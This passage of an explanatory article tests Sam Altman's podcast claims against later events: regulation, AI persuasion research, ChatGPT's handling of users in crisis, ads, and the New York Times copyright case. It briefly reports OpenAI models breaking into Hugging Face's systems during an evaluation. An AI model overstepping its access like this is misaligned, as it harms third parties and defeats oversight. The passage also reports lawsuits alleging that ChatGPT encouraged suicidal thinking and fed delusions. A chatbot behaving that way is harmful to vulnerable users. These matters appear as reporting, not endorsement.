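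By June 2025 the hosts thought Altman had changed his mind about regulation. They noted that he had asked Congress for it in 2023, but had since called for a light touch and backed federal preemption, a national rule that would stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. Altman replied that he still wanted some regulation, but objected to a "patchwork across the states". He also doubted that policymakers could keep up, though he stopped short of calling himself "jaded". A detailed law might take three years to write, he said, and the technology would have moved on by then. He wanted something adaptive that covered "the really risky capabilities".

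A week later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that House Republicans had put in their budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. Three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026. None has become law, and none would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Altman has so far got neither the single national rule nor the federal framework for risky capabilities that he wanted.

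On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on how far their models may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The suggested measure is perplexity, or how well a model predicts text, according to The Next Web's article *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A perplexity of ten means that, on average, the model's uncertainty about the next word is equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to game.

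For three years Altman has fairly consistently wanted rules for the most capable AI systems, with capability determining which systems are covered, but he has reversed himself on whether a government should be able to block them. In May 2023 he asked the Senate for an agency that could license powerful models and revoke those licences. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. The 2026 proposal brings back the idea that a company should have to prove its safeguards before going further, but starts with an agreement among the companies themselves.

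### Two warnings from 2023

In the first interview, Altman warned about AI that persuades voters one to one, with arguments tailored to each person. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 76,977 people. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, and the researchers measured how far their views moved compared with those of a control group.

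The version optimised most heavily for persuasion shifted people's views by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among those who initially disagreed. Giving a model personal information about the participant so that it could tailor its arguments added less than half a point on average. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect by as much as 51 percent, and better instructions by as much as 27 percent, mostly because the models made more factual claims. The same methods also made those claims less accurate.

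Altman was therefore right that one-to-one conversation is persuasive, but mostly wrong about why. The danger may be greater than he suggested, because a campaign can use these methods without personal data. But the participants had agreed to argue with a chatbot, and most voters have no reason to do that.

In the November 2023 interview, Altman also warned against letting powerful agents loose on the internet. Almost three years later, in July 2026, OpenAI reported an example of this risk when it disclosed that its own models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models, during an evaluation (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of developing a dangerous product without adequate safety procedures or oversight (The Jerusalem Post, *California sues OpenAI over alleged AI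 safety failures*). The state still has to prove its case.

### Users in crisis

In June 2025 the hosts asked about people whom ChatGPT had drawn into conspiracy theories or apparent mystical experiences. Altman said that OpenAI tried to cut off conversations heading in that direction, and to get ChatGPT to suggest professional help or talking to family when users were in crisis. He said he did not want to repeat the mistake of earlier technology companies, which had not reacted "quickly enough" to psychological harm. He said OpenAI had not worked out how to get a warning through to someone on the edge of a psychotic break.

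Four months later OpenAI estimated that, in a given week, about 0.15 percent of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With more than 800 million weekly users, that comes to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. ChatGPT's answers could therefore affect many people in crisis, although the figures do not show that it caused any of their distress, since many people in a population of that size would be in crisis anyway.

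OpenAI also tested those answers in a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The original GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 77 percent of the time, and an updated version did so 91 percent of the time. In June, Altman accurately described what OpenAI was trying to do, but ChatGPT often fell short of it.

The best-known case had already happened by the time Altman spoke. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and said in its court response that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards. If that is true, it supports Altman's literal claim that ChatGPT points people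 to help, but also shows how little such referrals can achieve. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, four over suicides and three over delusions or breakdowns. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a later suit alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan to kill him. Any court that considers these allegations will have to separate the chatbot's influence from illness and other causes.

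OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, including alerts to parents when a teenager may be in acute distress. It also began sending sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, and in early 2026 it started estimating users' ages to apply stricter limits to minors. In February 2026 it withdrew GPT-4o, the model Raine had used, from ChatGPT. OpenAI can act quickly. In April 2025 it took only days to reverse an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. But parental controls came almost three years after ChatGPT's launch and a month after the Raine lawsuit, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's promise to take the problem seriously "and rapidly".

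### Companions and adult content

Altman told the hosts in 2025 that he had been surprised by how well people understood the difference between talking to ChatGPT and talking to a friend. In October, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of weekly users, or more than a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That estimate is consistent with Altman's impression for the great majority of users.

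Romance with AI had come up in the 2023 interview too, along with looser limits for adults. OpenAI moved toward both in October 2025, when Altman announced that verified adults would be able to use ChatGPT for erotica from December. He said the company had reduced the serious mental health risks and could now "treat adult users like adults". OpenAI then postponed the feature to the first quarter of 2026, and in March of that year the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely.

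## Advertising, copyright and the New York Times lawsuit

ChatGPT carried no ads when Altman first appeared on *Hard Fork*. He told the hosts that this was intentional and that ads combined with AI could get "a little dystopic", but added, "We're not saying never." In 2024 he sounded more reluctant, telling a Harvard audience that he saw ads as a last resort. By mid-2025 he was softening, and said on OpenAI's podcast that he liked some Instagram ads.

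### Ads in ChatGPT

In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" and put advertising on hold so that staff would concentrate on improving ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced a test of ads for adults in the US who used the free version or Go, a subscription costing $8 a month. Plus, Pro and the business plans would have no ads.

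The test began on 9 February. OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's responses to earlier ads, according to OpenAI's *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT* (2026). It labels the ads and keeps them separate from the answer. Advertisers learn how many people saw or clicked on an ad, but cannot read anyone's chats. During the test, OpenAI showed no ads to users it believed to be under 18, and none near conversations about health or politics. Users of the free version could refuse ads if they accepted fewer messages a day.

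OpenAI uses separate systems to write ChatGPT's answers and choose its ads, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). But the ad system includes a language model that interprets the chat and suggests ads based on it. Advertisers don't see the conversations, but OpenAI uses them to decide which ads to show.

By late August, less than 200 days after launch, ChatGPT ads had reached an annual revenue rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By October they were in 89 countries, and OpenAI was about to test ads with pictures. In early December the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the annual rate was $3 billion after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holidays, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). These rates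 are projected from a short period to a full year, so a shopping holiday inflates them. Even $3 billion is less than $3 a year for each of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users.

Altman explained the decision on X in January by saying that many people want to use a lot of AI and don't want to pay for it. He had explicitly kept the option of advertising open in 2023, so he did not break a promise. His "last resort" remark is harder to defend, because OpenAI's January announcement called its subscription and enterprise businesses "already strong", and companies that have run out of alternatives don't usually describe themselves that way. However, OpenAI was also losing a great deal of money.

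In January 2026, OpenAI promised that ads would never influence ChatGPT's answers, that it would never sell users' data to advertisers, and that it would always offer a paid plan without ads. Anyone can check whether it still offers such a plan. Researchers could test whether ads influence the answers by asking the same questions from accounts with and without ads and comparing the responses.

### Learning, copying and who gets paid

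In the first interview, Altman argued that AI should be allowed to read and learn from published work as people do, but should not regurgitate it (reproduce it word for word or nearly so). He also argued that creators should share in the revenue, perhaps through GPTs.

Little came of sharing revenue through GPTs. OpenAI opened a store for them in January 2024 and said it would soon pay American builders according to how much people used their GPTs. That March it was testing payments with a small group, but it doesn't seem to have opened the scheme to builders in general. The scheme would have paid only people who built GPTs, so a novelist whose books were in the training data would have earned nothing without building one. OpenAI also promised to release Media Manager, a tool for creators to keep their work out of training, by 2025, but it missed that date.

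Large publishers did better. The Associated Press had signed a deal with OpenAI before the interview, and Axel Springer, the German owner of Politico and Business Insider, signed one a month after it. More than 20 publications followed in 2024, including The Atlantic, Condé Nast and Vox Media, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's deal with the newspaper's parent company, News Corp, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. These companies own large archives and can afford to sue. Altman had talked about creators in general, most of whom have no such deal.

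OpenAI says it was negotiating in good faith with the Times and learned of the lawsuit by reading about it in the paper. The Times has since licensed its articles to Amazon, so it doesn't object to AI companies using its work if they pay.

### Fair use and the two California rulings

Fair use is the US doctrine that allows some copying of copyrighted works without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. OpenAI and the publishers disagree about nearly all of these factors.

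When judges weigh the purpose of a use, they ask whether it is "transformative", which roughly means that it does something new with the work. In its main brief against the news publishers, *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), OpenAI argues that journalists write articles to engage readers, whereas it used them to extract patterns of language and facts about the world. The publishers reply that ChatGPT delivers news to readers, just as the articles do. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), they also say the defendants' own experts admit that the models did not need news articles to learn general skills.

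OpenAI says the second fair use factor favours it because news is mostly factual and copyright doesn't protect facts. On the third factor, it concedes that it may have copied whole articles, but says the test should be how much of them the public can see.

The fourth factor is probably the most contested. OpenAI's economist, Avi Goldfarb, found that people who took up ChatGPT did not visit the publishers' websites any less. OpenAI also says that more than 95 percent of the Times articles in the case are older than OpenAI itself, and that the Times has more subscribers than ever. The publishers say the defendants must prove there was no harm. They also fear that cheap imitations will flood their market. They calculate that generating a million 500-word news-style articles would cost about $6,800, according to PPC Land.

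OpenAI relies on two rulings on similar questions, both made by federal judges in California in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use. But he did not excuse Anthropic's collection of pirated books, and Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*. He stressed that the authors had made the wrong arguments and offered too little evidence, and wrote that training on protected work without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

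The judges disagreed about the comparison Altman had made on the podcast. Alsup thought the authors might as well complain about schools teaching children to write well, since that would also produce competing books. Chhabria rejected the analogy because a child who learns to write can't produce countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time. Chhabria's argument is stronger because the fourth fair use factor concerns the effect on the market, not whether a model learns as a person does, and a model can affect a market on a scale that no reader can.

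Neither ruling binds Judge Sidney Stein, who has the OpenAI case in New York and must follow the Supreme Court and the federal appeals court for his region. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* reports that the Times also says it has evidence of AI outputs competing with its work, which the California authors never showed for their books. Neither California case dealt with Browse, OpenAI's name for the feature that lets ChatGPT fetch current web pages to answer a question. Altman's argument about learning hardly applies to Browse, since the model looks up the article when the user asks. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court that training was likely fair use but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not.

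### Twenty-four cases in 20 million conversations

The Times attached to its complaint 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages of its articles almost word for word. It got most of them by giving the model the opening of an article and letting it continue. OpenAI replied that the Times had manipulated its prompts and that ordinary users don't use ChatGPT this way.

The filings of September 2026 contain much better evidence about ordinary users. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 verbatim cases, or 0.00012 percent. By OpenAI's account, the publishers' experts found rates between 0.000002 and 0.00011 percent, and the longest passages anyone identified were 29 and 43 words, far shorter than those in the complaint.

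Both sides also tested whether the models would regurgitate articles. OpenAI's expert asked about 710 randomly chosen articles and got no regurgitation in more than 68,000 answers. He then used prompts designed to extract the text of 19 articles and recovered an average of 2.3 percent of it. The publishers' experts sent more than 250 million prompts, some to models the public cannot use. OpenAI says these experts recovered parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the articles, and on average less than 4.4 percent of the text of each.

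ChatGPT's behavior with ordinary users now largely fits Altman's view that models must not regurgitate. GPT-4 fit it less well in 2023, when the right prompt could produce much of an article. The publishers assert rights in more than 10.8 million works, about six million of them from the Times, PPC Land reports. Even a share just under 2.6 percent would be more than 150,000 articles from the Times alone.

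None of these rates resolves the claim about training. Copyright law gives owners control over copying, and OpenAI copied the articles when it collected them and trained on them, before any user typed a prompt. A company could still need a defence for that copying even if its model never repeated a sentence. OpenAI recognises this distinction in a footnote to its brief, which says that any claim about a particular output would need a separate analysis.

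A low rate does help that defence. In 2015 the appeals court that Stein must follow let Google scan whole books because its search engine showed users only snippets. The authors' experts in that case had extracted 16 percent of a book, and OpenAI compares this with its 4.4 percent. But Google's snippets pointed people to books, whereas a ChatGPT answer may give the reader no reason to open the article.

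The publishers compare their articles with OpenAI's datasets to prove copying in training. The Times and the Daily News group, which publishes several regional papers, ask the court to rule now only on articles where 80 percent of the three-word sequences appear in OpenAI's copy and the two texts share 16 consecutive words. They want a jury to decide the rest. According to OpenAI, the publishers' experts contend that 6.3 million of the 10.8 million works were used in training. OpenAI says there is no evidence that the remaining 4.5 million or so were copied.

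According to PPC Land, OpenAI obtained a research collection of more than 1.8 million Times articles, published between 1987 and 2007, under a licence that allowed only non-commercial linguistic education, research and technology development. This acquisition looks particularly awkward for OpenAI. Altman's comparison with a human reader does little to defend it, because a reader who accepts a licence also has to keep to its terms.

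### The chat logs

Altman complained on stage, accurately, that the Times wanted OpenAI to keep even private and deleted chats. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang had ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days. The publishers had argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats.

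The order covered ChatGPT's free version, its consumer subscriptions and most developers. It did not cover ChatGPT's enterprise and university versions, or developers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data. Stein upheld it two days after the taping. In October 2025 Wang ended the general duty to preserve chats at both sides' request, effective 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and keep preserving chats from accounts the publishers had flagged.

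By then the parties were fighting over existing conversations. OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion of them. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million, with identifying details removed. OpenAI (2025) appealed to Stein later that month, and argued in an updated brief in December that the scale was far out of proportion to the needs of the case. In a letter to Wang, News Plaintiffs (2025) had already called OpenAI's privacy concern "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence. Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, and OpenAI complied.

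OpenAI's privacy argument had some merit, because people tell ChatGPT about their illnesses, jobs and marriages, and removing their names doesn't always make those conversations anonymous. But the publishers were right that the logs mattered. Lightcap had written in June 2025 that keeping users' data would not help resolve the lawsuit. In its brief fifteen months later, OpenAI used the 24 cases in 20 million conversations as its main evidence that regurgitation is rare.

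This only partly undercuts Lightcap, who was objecting to a duty to keep nearly everyone's deleted chats indefinitely. The sample came from conversations between December 2022 and November 2024, so it predates the order, and the publishers could have had it without the order. The brief does show that chat logs in general were useful evidence, contrary to the impression he gave, but it doesn't show that the extra months of deleted chats were useful.

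The sample also has a gap, because most chats that users deleted in those two years would have been gone before anyone drew it. If the publishers are right that people who evade paywalls tend to delete their chats, 24 is an undercount by an unknown amount. In 2026 the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI over deleted logs. That motion was still pending in September, so for the time being they sought judgment on ChatGPT's outputs only against Microsoft.

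### Waiting for Judge Stein

OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers all asked Stein for summary judgment on 4 September 2026, a ruling without a trial that a judge can give when the material facts are not in dispute. In August, Stein had dismissed some of the claims brought by the Times and by Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and PCMag.

The Justice Department sided with OpenAI the day before the motions, arguing that the public benefit of training outweighs any competitive harm to publishers, according to Axios. The government is not a party to the case, and its view does not bind Stein. Axios also notes that the Trump administration has tied its economic and national security goals to AI infrastructure, so the government is not a neutral adviser.

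The publishers filed their opposition on 23 October. In part of it, they respond to OpenAI's claim that they had implicitly allowed Browse to copy their pages by not blocking it sooner. OpenAI had announced in March 2023 how websites could block its browsing software, and the Times took almost a year to do so. The publishers say that copyright does not require owners to opt out, and that they had objected through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing.

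On 6 November Stein accepted 56 briefs from people and groups outside the case (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The economist Joseph Stiglitz and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the publishers and authors, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Library Association supported OpenAI and Microsoft.

The publishers want damages for each article rather than each newspaper issue. Their experts say 6.3 million works went into training. If all of them qualified, the usual statutory minimum of $750 per work would come to about $4.7 billion.

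Stein had not ruled by early December 2026. In the parallel case brought by book authors, the last briefs were in by 24 November, and the court had not scheduled a hearing, according to The Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026). If Stein finds that the material facts are in dispute, some or all of the Times's case could go to trial in 2027.
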